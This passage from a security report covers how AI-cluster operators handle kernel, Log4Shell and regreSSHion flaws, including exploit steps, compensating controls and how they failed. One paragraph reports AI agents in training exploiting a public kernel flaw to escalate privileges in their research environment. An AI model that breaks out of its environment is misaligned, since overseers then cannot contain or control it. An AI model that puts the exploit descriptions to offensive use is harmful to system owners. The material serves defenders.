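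Norway's operator, Sigma2, restricted logins, patched and rebooted three machines, and had them back in service about eight hours after opening the incident. Its notice, *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026), warned users that running jobs might be delayed or interrupted. ARCHER2's restart in June disrupted users less but took more than ten times as long.

Even if a provider patches its own machines quickly, its customers still have to patch the machines they control. Křenková (2026), in *Security Patches for "Copy Fail" and "Copy Fail 2 Dirtyfrag" Vulnerabilities*, explained that the Czech grid could not patch its users' own virtual machines. Hyperstack, a GPU cloud, told customers in its *Security advisory* (2026) to apply a temporary measure to every Linux virtual machine themselves. A laboratory that rents its cluster should establish in advance who restarts which machines.

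Sites that restarted promptly soon had to restart again. EGI SVG issued a second critical warning, for CVE-2026-43284 (EGI SVG, 2026), and a third, for Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300; EGI SVG, 2026). Each flaw had a public exploit that was easy to use. Some distributions had no fixed kernel at first, so sites had to apply a temporary measure and then reboot when the fix arrived.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was training used a recent, publicly known kernel flaw to gain greater privileges in its research environment, according to Nanos and colleagues. OpenAI did not name the flaw, but Nanos and colleagues guess that it was Fragnesia, which they date to 23 May. If they are right, at least one machine had gone more than six weeks without an effective fix.

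The networking flaw that Heaton described, CVE-2026-98432, forced another round of restarts in the autumn. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an exploit that took full control of a test server in 53 minutes, without a password. The exploit worked on servers using multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes. Programs written in recent versions of Go turn on multipath TCP by default when they accept connections, and much container management software is written in Go. An attacker inside an air-gapped cluster could use such a flaw to move from one node to the next.

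Linux's developers released the fix between 11 and 18 October. *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported on 29 October that Debian, Amazon, Oracle and SUSE had fixed at least some of their kernels, while Ubuntu and Red Hat had not. *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw While Ubuntu Releases Fixes* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Red Hat's fix came in November, when Ubuntu's was still in testing. Operators who had pinned Ubuntu or Red Hat could not have met a three-day deadline with the vendor's kernel, however quickly they restarted their nodes.

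These four kernel flaws would have forced four restarts of the example training run. Each restart would have used 12,288 accelerator-hours, and together they would have used about 0.03% of the cluster's computing for the year.

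## Compensating controls while a fix is pending, and the test of Log4Shell

In November 2026, operators who had pinned Ubuntu could not yet install a finished kernel fix for the multipath TCP flaw, so they had to protect their machines some other way. Java users had a similar problem that month. In *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, Kovacs (2026) reported on 19 November that attackers were probing for a Java flaw, CVE-2026-114938, while Cisco, Red Hat and other vendors were still working on fixes. Nobody had confirmed a successful attack.

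A compensating control can end the exposure window before the fix arrives, but only if it stops the attack. Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) is a good test of this because organisations around the world tried almost every kind of control against it within a few weeks in December 2021, and some of the official ones did not work.

### Kinds of control

The most direct control is to block access to the flaw. A firewall rule can keep untrusted machines from reaching the vulnerable program, or staff can disconnect the machine running it. Virtual patching is a narrower control, in which a filter in front of the program inspects each request and drops any that look like the exploit, leaving the program unchanged. For websites and similar services, the filter is usually a web application firewall.

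Operators can also switch off the vulnerable feature. On servers where no job needed multipath TCP, turning it off would have protected them from the published exploit. Some changes of this kind create other weaknesses. For example, setting OpenSSH's login time limit to zero blocks regreSSHion but makes it easier for an attacker to tie up the login service.

If the attack might still succeed, operators can limit what the attacker gains. They can run the program under an account with few privileges, keep keys off the machine, and put the machine on a network that can't reach the weights. Detection is the weakest kind of control, because an alarm doesn't stop anything unless somebody responds in time.

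Red Hat argues that engineers have long known these techniques, and that the hard part is applying them quickly to many systems without breaking something else. It suggests letting a scanner's alert automatically trigger the first steps, which move the machine to an isolated network. The same workflow lifts the isolation once the machine is patched and passes its health checks. That would suit an inference server, but isolating a node in a synchronous training run could stop the whole run, so a person should make that decision.

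### What makes a control acceptable

Anyone who proposes a control should be able to name the attack step it blocks. An adequate answer would be "the exploit has to contact an outside server, and this rule blocks that connection," rather than just "we have a firewall." Naming the step also shows whether two controls back each other up, because one bypass may defeat both if they act on the same step.

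Staff then need to test the control on the pinned version. For a flaw that makes a program contact an attacker's server, they can set up a harmless server, trigger the flaw on a test machine and see whether a connection arrives. They should run this test both before and after applying the control. Without the first run, the lack of a connection might only mean that the test was faulty. They also need to run normal jobs, because a control that breaks the cluster's work will not stay in place for long.

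Finally, each control needs an owner and an expiry date a few weeks after the fix is due to be installed. The owner watches for news that attackers have found a way around the control. On the expiry date, the owner either confirms that the fix is in place and removes the control, or renews it with a written reason.

### How a logged string ran code

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write logs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. JFrog's *Log4j Log4Shell 0-Day Vulnerability* explains the feature behind the flaw, message lookup substitution, which replaced certain marked strings with other text as Log4j wrote a log entry. If someone typed *${java:version}* as a username and the program logged the failed login, the log would show the server's Java version instead of the typed text.

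One kind of lookup used JNDI, Java's standard interface for finding things in directories, which can send queries to other machines. The maintainers accepted it from an outside contributor in July 2013. An attack took six steps:

1. The attacker sent a JNDI lookup containing the address of their own server, in any field that the program would log.
2. Log4j evaluated the string instead of just recording it.
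3. A part of Log4j called the *JndiLookup* class passed the address to Java's directory interface.
4. The victim's machine connected to the attacker's server, usually through LDAP, a common directory protocol.
5. The reply directed Java to a piece of code, which Java downloaded and ran.
6. The attacker could now do whatever the program had permission to do.

The attacker didn't need a password, and the program that logged the string didn't have to be the one that received it. A web server might pass a username to a billing system, which might pass it to a central log server, and any of the three could run the code.

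The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) lists the measures that organisations used when they couldn't upgrade at once. The board was a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government had set up to investigate major incidents. Most of the measures correspond to a step of the attack:

| Step | Control | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The string arrives | Filter requests | Attackers disguise the string, or send it by a route without a filter |
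| 2. Log4j evaluates it | Turn off message lookups | Log4j still evaluates lookups in other places |
| 3. *JndiLookup* acts on it | Delete that class | Other kinds of lookup still work; hidden copies keep the class |
| 4. The machine connects out | Block outbound traffic | The attacker's server may be inside the network |
| 5. Java runs the code | Use a newer Java version | The attacker can use code already on the machine |
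| 6. The attacker uses the access | Reduce privileges; separate networks | The attack succeeds but does less damage |

Filtering was quick to set up but easy to evade. Attackers could build "jndi" out of other lookups, so a filter searching for those four letters would miss it. In *Apache Log4j Java Library*, NCSC Ireland expected attackers to bypass the filter and valued it mainly because it would leave security staff with fewer alerts to examine.

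By default, newer versions of Java do not run code from a remote address, which blocks step 5 as described above. JFrog warned against relying on this default. The attacker's server can instead send data that makes Java misuse "gadget" classes, which are ordinary code already installed with the application. A large application contains many libraries, and operators are unlikely to know whether any of them can serve as a gadget.

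Blocking outbound traffic was a stronger control, and most servers in a cluster don't need to contact arbitrary machines. But the block must include DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. An attacker can put a second lookup inside the first, so that the name of the attacker's server contains a secret from the victim's machine. The machine then reveals the secret in its DNS query for that name. *Log4j Threat Brief* notes that attackers could steal environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys, even where a firewall stopped the code download.

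### The official advice that failed

In its early guidance, which OODA Loop reproduced, CISA told organisations to set *log4j2.formatMsgNoLookups* to true until they had installed patches. The setting was supposed to stop Log4j from evaluating strings in log messages. Apache now lists it among its discredited measures, along with a change to the log format that had the same purpose.

The setting turned off lookups in ordinary messages, but Log4j still evaluated them elsewhere. Programs that used *Logger.printf* or certain custom message types could still be vulnerable. Attackers could also exploit the thread context, which holds details that a program attaches to its log entries, such as the user's login name. If the log layout used a lookup to insert the login name, Log4j also evaluated any lookup the user had typed as the name.

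The setting also worked only in version 2.10 and later. On an older version, Log4j would have ignored it without any error message from Java. Pinned software is particularly at risk because it may be older than the versions the advice was written for. A test with a harmless server would have revealed the problem within minutes.

Version 2.15.0, the first official fix, had a similar weakness. It turned off message lookups by default and allowed JNDI connections only to the same machine. Attackers could still get a string evaluated through the thread context, and researchers found ways around the restriction on connections. An attack through the thread context could bypass both the changed setting and 2.15.0, so a site that had applied both might have wrongly counted them as two layers of protection.

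Deleting the *JndiLookup* class proved more reliable. Apache still accepts this as a way to prevent remote code execution, but warns that users can still submit other lookups that crash the program or copy private data into the logs. Apache calls upgrading the only real solution.

In a pinned cluster, deleting the class changes the library's hash, so nodes that check hashes will reject the edited file. Staff have to sign it and put it in the mirror like any other release. Reviewing it is easy because the only difference from the approved file should be the missing class. The Java programs then need to restart, since they may already have loaded the class.

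### What an isolated cluster still risked

A cluster with no outside connection would have blocked step 4 even before Log4Shell was disclosed. An attacker on the internet could not have used the standard exploit, even if somebody had carried the string across the air gap in a file name or a dataset.

An attacker already inside the cluster could have used a compromised job on one node to run the LDAP server that the exploit needed, then caused a more privileged program on another node to log the server's address. Version 2.15.0 was also weak against an inside attacker because it still allowed connections to the same machine, where a hostile job might be running. Apache says the flaw left in 2.15.0 allowed local code execution in all environments, but remote code execution only in some.

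Logging systems are an attractive target in such a cluster because they collect text from everywhere, including the least trusted nodes, and often run in the management zone. A recent case involved Graylog, a log collection program. *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026) reports the security company Hunt.io's findings about a campaign between May and September 2026, in which an unknown attacker used Log4Shell to run commands on at least two servers connected with Ukraine's state data exchange.

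The attacker put the string in the username field of Graylog's login interface and used the CommonsBeanutils2 gadget chain. Six seconds after the exploit started, one server requested a script from the attacker's machine. The script opened a connection back to the attacker, who then examined a database of 6.8 million documents. Hunt.io found evidence that the attacker had obtained summary figures, but none that they had copied the documents.

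Judging by the gadget chain, a newer Java version might not have stopped this attack. Blocking outbound traffic should have stopped it, because the server had to contact the attacker's machine to fetch the script and again to open the return connection. An attacker inside an air-gapped cluster could have used the same method with a machine on the internal network. Operators therefore need to restrict connections between nodes as well as those to the outside.

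Isolation makes detection more useful. CISA's *Apache Log4j Vulnerability Guidance* told organisations to watch for unusual outbound traffic, including LDAP. During the 2021 emergency, many could not tell attackers from researchers scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. Outside researchers cannot scan an air-gapped cluster, so a JNDI string in its logs almost certainly comes from the operators' own tests or an attacker. Nodes may legitimately use LDAP for logins, so the alarm should trigger on LDAP connections to anything except the known directory servers.

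### Four releases in 18 days

An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. The maintainers worked on the fix in public from 29 November, so anyone watching the project could have studied it 11 days before the release. On 9 December, a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of an exploit, and Apache brought the release forward to the next day. Researchers then examined Log4j more closely and found further flaws.

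| Flaw published, December 2021 | Fixed in | What the flaw allowed | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December: CVE-2021-44228 | 2.15.0 | Anyone who could get a string logged could run code | 10.0 |
| 14 December: CVE-2021-45046 | 2.16.0 | The same through the thread context, with some log layouts | 3.7, later 9.0 |
| 18 December: CVE-2021-45105 | 2.17.0 | A lookup that referred to itself could crash the program, with some log layouts | 5.9 |
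| 28 December: CVE-2021-44832 | 2.17.1 | Someone who could edit the logging configuration could run code | 6.6 |

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the rapid releases confused defenders, who had to keep working out which version they needed. A site that opened a separate exception for each release would have needed four in 18 days. At the rates used earlier, an exception takes 80 hours of review, 16 of them urgent. Four would take 320 hours, or two full weeks for a team of four reviewers. The team could cut this to 128 hours by doing four urgent reviews and then one full review of all the changes up to 2.17.1.

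Not every release needed an exception. Only someone who could already edit the logging configuration could exploit the last flaw, and the third required a particular log layout, which staff could check for. The second was harder to judge because Apache first described it as a way to crash the program and gave it a severity score of 3.7. A site that relied on that description would have sent 2.16.0 through the routine timetable, leaving the faulty 2.15.0 on its last nodes until 3 January.

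A calmer alternative would have been for the operators to use one small exception to delete the *JndiLookup* class from their pinned version, and let the newer releases go through the ordinary soak. Version 2.16.0 came out on the fourth day of the soak for 2.15.0, so they would never have installed 2.15.0, the faulty fix. Version 2.17.0 came out on the fourth day of the soak for 2.16.0. The operators would have signed 2.17.0 on 28 December and finished the rollout on 7 January.

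Under this plan, crashes and leaks into the logs would have remained possible for four weeks. That might have been acceptable on enclave nodes that ran only reviewed code. Where untrusted jobs could send strings to a shared logging system, operators would have had more reason to install 2.16.0 quickly. In both cases, the plan depended on finding every copy of the class.

Some sites running older software avoided part of the problem. Those still on Java 6 or 7 skipped the faulty first fix, version 2.15.0, because it required Java 8. They had no official release to install on 10 December, but Apache later published backports for Java 7 (2.12.2, 2.12.3 and 2.12.4) and Java 6 (2.3.1 and 2.3.2). Log4j 1.x had no message lookups, but its support had ended in 2015, and Apache no longer checked it for new flaws.

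### Amazon's hot patch

A hot patch changes a program while it is running. Amazon released one for Log4Shell on 12 December 2021. TechTarget's *AWS Log4Shell hot patch vulnerable to privilege escalation* reported that it also protected against the second flaw, so in that respect it was better than version 2.15.0.

A version that covered containers followed on 14 December. Avrahami (2022), in *AWS's Log4Shell Hot Patch Vulnerable to Container Escape and Privilege Escalation*, explains how it worked and what was wrong with it. Avrahami was a researcher at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team.

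The hot patch service ran on the host and continuously looked for processes named "java". When it found one in a container, it ran that container's *java* program twice, once to learn the version and once to insert the fix. It ran the program as root, with full root privileges and without most of the restrictions that normally confine a container. An attacker could therefore take control of the host by putting a malicious program named *java* in a container and waiting for the service to run it.

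The container didn't need to include real Java or Log4j. Common precautions, such as running containers without root privileges, did not help. Hosts running Bottlerocket were also vulnerable, through a separate version of the hot patch. On many machines, an ordinary process outside any container could gain full control the same way.

For a company that ran only its own trusted Java programs, the hot patch was probably a good choice. Avrahami credited it with stopping countless attacks and advised anyone still vulnerable to Log4Shell to deal with that first. The hot patch was riskier for a cluster that runs unreviewed code, because it let a hostile container take over any host on which the service was running. Without it, such a container could attack only programs that used Log4j.

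The repairs took much longer than the original work:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2021 | Amazon releases the hot patch with container support |
| 17 December | Java packages on Amazon Linux begin to install it automatically |
| 20 December | Unit 42 finds the flaws |
| 23 December | Amazon releases its first fixes |
| 27 December | Unit 42 reports ways around them |
| 19 April 2022 | Amazon releases the final fixes |

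Amazon had therefore offered a vulnerable hot patch for 126 days. Many users may have kept it running even after upgrading Log4j, because they had little reason to remove an extra layer of protection. An expiry date would have given them a reason to do so. On clusters managed with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, deleting the component that had installed the hot patch was not enough, because the service kept running on every node. A control's owner should therefore check the nodes before recording its removal.

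The automatic installation could also have brought the hot patch into a pinned cluster unnoticed. Staff who imported a routine Java update after 17 December would have found a new package among its dependencies. Reviewers should have asked why a Java update needed a service with root privileges.

Like a live kernel patch, a hot patch needs the same urgent review as any other fix. Review is even more important for the unofficial "micropatches" that NCSC Ireland mentioned as a possible way to limit risk, because fewer people will have examined them. If operators can block the attack by changing a firewall rule or deleting a class, they should prefer that to adding a privileged program.

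### Hidden copies

For most organisations, the main difficulty was finding Log4j in their systems. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about a year's work for 16 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which heard from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, found that such efforts delayed other important work, including the response to other vulnerabilities.

Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and the people running the finished software often didn't know it was there. Software bills of materials, which list a program's components, are meant to solve this problem. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used them, and none reported finding vulnerable copies that way. The lists lacked consistent fields and often omitted version numbers.

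Google (2021) measured how far the problem had spread in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages. On 16 December, it initially counted 35,863 affected packages, or more than 8% of the collection. That count included packages that used only *log4j-api*, a related component that turned out not to be vulnerable. The corrected count was over 17,000, or about 4%, which was still twice the average for a security advisory about a Maven package.

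Most of the packages in the first count used Log4j only through other packages, and in a majority of cases it was five levels down. The maintainers at each level may have to release a new version before the next level can use the fix. Java projects usually name one exact version of each package they need, so a fix does not spread by itself. JavaScript projects more often accept a range of versions, so they can pick up a new release the next time somebody builds them, whether it contains a fix or malicious code.

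Operators who build their own Java software don't have to wait for every package in the dependency chain to be updated. When parts of a program specify different versions of a library, Maven uses the version specified nearest the top of the dependency tree. Staff can therefore specify the fixed version of Log4j in their own project to replace the one specified five levels down. They then need to test whether the packages in between still work with it. This does not help with a vendor's finished product, or with copies of Log4j that a developer has merged into another file.

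Hidden copies also weaken the best temporary measure, deleting *JndiLookup*. The command Apache published for this looks in the current folder for files with Log4j's usual name, so it misses copies packed inside larger files. Blocking outbound traffic protects the copies nobody has found, as long as their machines are behind the block. This is a good reason to use both controls together.

The board had expected serious damage, but by July 2022 it knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and exploitation seemed lower than many experts had predicted. The evidence was limited because many organisations did not record such attacks and reporting was mostly voluntary. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

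### Vulnerable copies still in use

That forecast looks reasonable so far. Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, tracks the share of Log4j downloads that are versions with Log4Shell. That share fell from 40% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. Progress seems to have stalled since then, as Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) again found about 13%, or some 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads in 2025. In the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% to 29%.

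Downloads are an imperfect measure of what people are running. An automated build may fetch the same old file thousands of times, while a cluster with an offline mirror fetches it once and may then run it for years. Surveys of applications are more direct, but their results differ. ITPro's *Log4j* reports that, about two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode analyzed 38,278 applications that used the library and found the original flaw in 2.8% of them. Another 3.8% ran version 2.17.0, which lacks only the last of the four fixes.

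ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports a higher figure from the security company Contrast Security, which found in late 2024 that 12% of the Java applications it monitored still used vulnerable builds of Log4j. The two companies studied different applications, and Contrast may have counted more flaws under "vulnerable", so the difference doesn't show that the problem grew.

Sonatype blames habit for much of this. Developers choose a version once and don't look at it again as long as the program works, or they receive Log4j through another package that nobody feels responsible for. The same habits could easily develop on a pinned cluster, but its operators control the only source of packages. Once they have moved to a fixed version, they can delete the vulnerable ones from the mirror. Any build that still pulls one from the mirror will then fail until somebody updates it.

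## regreSSHion, a flaw that an update brought back

Deleting old versions from the mirror makes sense when the newer ones are safer, as they were for Log4j. But regreSSHion (CVE-2024-6387), a flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH, affected newer versions and spared many of the older ones still in use. OpenSSH's developers fixed the bug in 2006, then accidentally brought it back in version 8.5p1. The security company Qualys disclosed it on 1 July 2024.

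### How the race works

A client that connects to an OpenSSH server has 120 seconds to log in by default. If it doesn't, a timer interrupts the server program, which runs a short routine to log the timeout and close the connection. The timer can interrupt the program at any moment, even halfway through another operation. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) describes an attack that exploits this:

1. The attacker connects and sends a specially built public key, but holds back the last byte.
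2. Just before the time runs out, the attacker sends that byte. The server starts to process the key, which means reserving and releasing many pieces of memory.
3. The timer interrupts the server while it is partway through updating its records of which memory is free.
4. The timeout routine calls *syslog()* to write a log entry. In glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, that function also reserves memory, so it uses the half-updated records.
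5. If the attacker has arranged the memory carefully enough, the server runs the attacker's code with full root privileges.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the exact timing of events. The interruption rarely comes at the right instant, so the attacker has to try thousands of times.

The 2006 fix made the routine exit without logging on systems where logging was unsafe. It relied on one line of source code that told the compiler to leave out the logging. In October 2020, a developer reorganising the logging code accidentally removed that line.

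### Ten thousand tries

Qualys attacked three 32-bit systems and needed about 10,000 tries on average for each.

| System and OpenSSH version | Connections at once | Time limit | Average time to gain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 3.0, 3.4p1 | 10 | 600 seconds | About 1 week |
| Ubuntu 6.06, 4.2p1 | 10 | 120 seconds | 1–2 days |
| Debian 12.5, 9.2p1 | 100 | 120 seconds | 6–8 hours |

The time needed to win the race is roughly the number of tries times the time limit, divided by the number of simultaneous connections. For Debian 12.5, that gives 10,000 × 120 / 100 = 12,000 seconds, or a little over three hours. The total doubles because Linux loads glibc at a random address, which Qualys could guess correctly only half the time.

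On 64-bit systems, which include practically every server in an AI cluster, there are many more possible addresses. Qualys had begun work on a 64-bit attack but stopped when it noticed a public bug report about a server freeze with the same cause, and immediately contacted OpenSSH's developers. It hoped such an attack would take less than a week. In its release notes, OpenSSH (2024) called a 64-bit attack possible but not demonstrated, and expected attackers to improve on Qualys's methods. Qualys itself had needed about a month to win the race for the first time on the oldest system, then cut the average to a week with better timing.

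Qualys tested virtual machines over a connection whose delays varied by about 10 milliseconds. An attacker on a compromised cluster node would probably have a steadier connection and might need fewer tries. But thousands of timed-out logins from one node should be easy to spot if someone monitors the logs.

Supposed exploit code soon appeared online. Qualys (2024) examined one widely shared example and called it "essentially empty code". The security-ratings company Bitsight reported in *Don't RegreSSH* (Edwards, 2024) that another was malicious, so staff who try an exploit during the fast track's shortened test should treat it as hostile software. Bitsight also reported that the flaw was still not in the KEV catalogue a few weeks after disclosure.

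Under the adapted version of CISA's table, SSH counts as exposed on a node that unreviewed jobs can reach. The deadline is three days if attackers can automate the exploit and 14 days if they can't. Fourteen days seems defensible for 64-bit nodes, provided operators apply an interim control at once.

### Removing the time limit or restricting access

Setting *LoginGraceTime* to 0 in the server's configuration removes the time limit. The timer never starts, so it can't interrupt the server, and the attack fails at step 3. Staff only have to restart the SSH service to apply the change.

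The disadvantage is that the server no longer disconnects clients that fail to log in. By default, it starts refusing some new connections once 10 clients are waiting to log in, and refuses all of them at 100. An attacker can stop anyone else from logging in by opening 100 connections and leaving them idle. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-6387* recommends using a firewall and a tool such as fail2ban, which blocks addresses with suspicious activity. It also warns that installing the fixed package does not remove the setting, so this control, like any other, needs an expiry date.

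The alternative is to restrict access to SSH. Where no patch was available, the SANS Internet Storm Center suggested allowing connections only from specific addresses, or limiting the rate of new connections. By the arithmetic above, a limit of one waiting connection would lengthen the 32-bit attack from hours to about four weeks. An attacker who controlled several machines could get around a per-address limit.

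On a cluster's management network, restricting access is the better first choice. Administrators usually connect through a few jump boxes, so a firewall can block SSH from everywhere else without disrupting their work. Removing the login time limit with *LoginGraceTime 0* would let one compromised machine lock out the staff trying to install the fix. That setting is more useful on the jump boxes, which have to accept connections from many people, together with a limit on connections from each address. It also suits compute nodes whose jobs use SSH to start processes on other nodes, because blocking SSH between them would stop the jobs.

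### A second flaw in Red Hat's edition

While reviewing Qualys's findings, the security researcher Solar Designer (2024) found a related flaw, CVE-2024-6409. In 2021, an OpenSSH developer had noticed a side effect of the returned bug but couldn't see why it had started, and replaced one function call in the timeout routine with another. The new call was safe in OpenSSH's own edition, but Red Hat's edition included an extra patch for audit logging that made it unsafe.

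The flaw affected Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, systems derived from it and some older Fedora releases. An attacker who exploited it would control only a low-privilege child process, so Red Hat's *CVE-2024-6409* rated it Moderate, while the first flaw was rated Important. Nobody had tried to exploit it when Solar Designer disclosed it on 8 July. FreeBSD had a similar problem because its developers had added their own code for blocking hostile addresses. Debian's *CVE-2024-7589* records that this code could let an attacker run commands as root.

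Solar Designer apologised for not disclosing both flaws on the same day. Red Hat was apparently already preparing its first fix and wasn't ready to add the second. A cluster that installed the first fix right away would have needed another within ten days. Setting *LoginGraceTime 0*, which removes the login time limit, blocked both attacks, whereas starting the server with the *-e* option fully blocked only the first. Operators who removed the time limit on 1 July could have waited for the second package and updated once.

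### Backports with old version numbers

OpenSSH's complete fix was awkward for pinned sites. The developers had made it on 6 June as part of a large change that lets the server penalise misbehaving clients, and that change depended on an even larger one. Qualys warned that the fix might be hard to backport. Miller (2024), an OpenSSH developer, posted a patch for people who didn't want to upgrade. It adds only two lines, which leave out the unsafe logging again.

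Automated tools might have backported the small patch but struggled with the large one. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best success rate fell from 85.2% on the structurally simplest patches to 24.0% on the most complex.

Upgrading to OpenSSH 9.8 would also have changed how the server behaved. By default, the new version penalizes an address after repeated failed logins by temporarily refusing its connections. If all administrators connect through one jump box, one person's mistakes could lock everyone out unless staff first exempt the jump box's address.

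The Linux distributions therefore backported the fix and kept their old version numbers.

| System | Exposed to regreSSHion? | Fixed package |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat 6, 7 and 8 | No | None needed |
| Red Hat 9 | Yes | 8.7p1-38.el9_4.1; 8.7p1-38.el9_4.4 for the second flaw |
| Debian 11 | No | None needed |
| Debian 12 | Yes | 9.2p1-2+deb12u3 |
| Ubuntu 20.04 and older | No | None needed |
| Ubuntu 22.04 | Yes | 8.9p1-3ubuntu0.10 |
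| Ubuntu 24.04 | Yes | 9.6p1-3ubuntu13.3 |

The Red Hat package numbers come from Snyk (2024), the Debian numbers from Debian's *CVE-2024-6387*, and the Ubuntu numbers from Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-6387*. Ubuntu 24.04 contained the faulty code, but Qualys found that an unrelated Ubuntu change made it unexploitable.

A scanner that reads only "8.9p1" will report a patched Ubuntu 22.04 server as vulnerable. Censys' *July 2, 2024 Advisory* (2024) offered a search for vulnerable servers on the internet that matched versions from 8.5 up to 9.8 and excluded six Ubuntu, Debian and FreeBSD builds. Excluding builds this way doesn't work for Red Hat, whose servers don't show the build to connecting clients. Operators of a pinned cluster can avoid the problem by checking the full package version on each node.

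### How quickly servers got the fix

Ubuntu's security team sent its notice (Barbosa, 2024) about three hours after Qualys's advisory. Attackers could have started much earlier, though, because by then the fix had been public for 25 days under a description that didn't mention the flaw. Such gaps are normal. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 CVEs with patches on GitHub and found that developers had committed the fix before publication in 97.1% of cases, by a median of 18 days.

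The most detailed evidence on how fast administrators install OpenSSH fixes comes from earlier flaws. West and Moore, in *Longitudinal Study of Internet-Facing OpenSSH Update Patterns*, used near-weekly internet scans to follow Ubuntu servers through 27 CVEs between 2015 and 2019. Administrators reacted to Ubuntu's backports, not to the CVE announcements or OpenSSH's own releases. For CVE-2016-10009, the number of vulnerable servers kept growing until the backport came, 383 days after the CVE. Administrators then quickly patched more than a million machines.

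The median wait for a backport was 12 days, but seven of the 27 flaws, one of them disputed, never got one. Staff therefore need to follow OpenSSH's announcements as well as their vendor's notices, or some published flaws could stay open indefinitely.

West and Moore also measured how misleading version numbers can be. In an August 2020 scan, about 80% of Ubuntu servers looked more than three years out of date by OpenSSH version, yet about 80% were running the latest Ubuntu build. That scan may overstate how well administrators keep up with patches, because at any given time during the study, between 40% and 80% of machines lacked a backport they could have installed.

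Software without backports may fare much worse. Ollama, a program for running AI models, doesn't release patches for old versions, so users have to upgrade to get a fix. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked whether publicly reachable servers moved to the versions that fixed five flaws. Only 0.43–2.90% of the addresses with vulnerable versions had upgraded by February 2026, and 30–65% had disappeared from the scans. Many of these servers were probably abandoned experiments, so the figures don't show how a professional team would behave.

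### Versions that never had the flaw

OpenSSH versions from 4.4p1 until just before 8.5p1 contained the 2006 fix and were safe from regreSSHion, so a cluster pinned to Red Hat 8 needed no exception, interim control or restart. Clusters pinned to versions before 4.4p1 were vulnerable unless somebody had backported the fix correctly.

Edwards estimated that about 78% of the OpenSSH servers Bitsight could identify ran versions without the flaw. Even so, *Guidance on the Critical OpenSSH Vulnerability regreSSHion*, from the internet company Akamai, reports that 75% of the networks Akamai observed had at least one machine with a vulnerable version, and one recently built server is enough to expose a network of older ones.

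Operators can check whether their pinned version ever had a flaw without waiting for the vendor. On the day of the disclosure, a user asked on a Debian mailing list about Debian 10, whose long-term support had ended the day before. Ola (2024), a Debian developer, searched the older source code for the faulty 2020 change and confirmed that it wasn't there. Debian's public tracker often names the change that introduced a flaw, so a pinned cluster's staff could do the same check in the first hour of the fast track. They should search the vendor's source rather than OpenSSH's, because the vendor may have added faulty code.

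### How often an older version is safer

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* traced 140 vulnerabilities found in the OpenBSD operating system over the 7.5 years up to November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in version 2.3, the oldest release studied, and 53 arrived with later releases. A site that stayed on version 2.3 throughout would have avoided those 53 but kept the other 87, unless somebody backported the fixes. It would probably have kept more than 87, because the study left out flaws in old versions that no longer affected the current release.

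A short delay would have achieved much less. A site that always stayed one release (about six months) behind would have avoided only the flaws found while the release that introduced them was still the newest. By the counts in *Milk or Wine*, that was 8 of the 135 flaws found after version 2.4 came out, or 6%.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader estimate from 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects. A flaw stayed in the code for about four years on average before developers fixed it. The average was about two years for the browser Chromium and seven for the cryptography library OpenSSL. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) likewise found that flaws typically went undetected for 218 weeks (about four years), though its method probably overstates their age.

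Alexopoulos and colleagues found that these lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. If *T* is the average lifetime and *a* is the age of the pinned version, the share of newly fixed flaws too recent to affect it is about 1 − *e*^(−*a*/*T*).

| Age of the pinned version | Chromium (*T* = 2 years) | All projects (*T* = 4 years) | OpenSSL (*T* = 7 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 3% | 1% | 1% |
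| 1 year | 39% | 22% | 13% |
| 3 years | 78% | 53% | 35% |

These percentages are rough. For a six-month delay and a four-year average, the formula gives 12%, twice the share in the OpenBSD data. But both methods show, as the npm figures given earlier did, that waiting a few weeks keeps out almost no accidental flaws. Both methods also suggest that a pin several years old avoids a substantial share of them.

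Pinning an old version can also keep a flaw that later changes removed by accident. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux kernel bug, CVE-2017-18174, that a developer introduced in 2015. A code cleanup removed it about a year later, but nobody labelled the cleanup a security fix, so a site that accepted only security fixes would have kept the bug. Developers reintroduced it six months after the cleanup and fixed it within a month.

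Newer releases don't reliably introduce fewer mistakes. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with time, but more recent developers did not necessarily write more secure code. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that developers often introduced flaws during maintenance work, and most of those responsible had a heavy workload.

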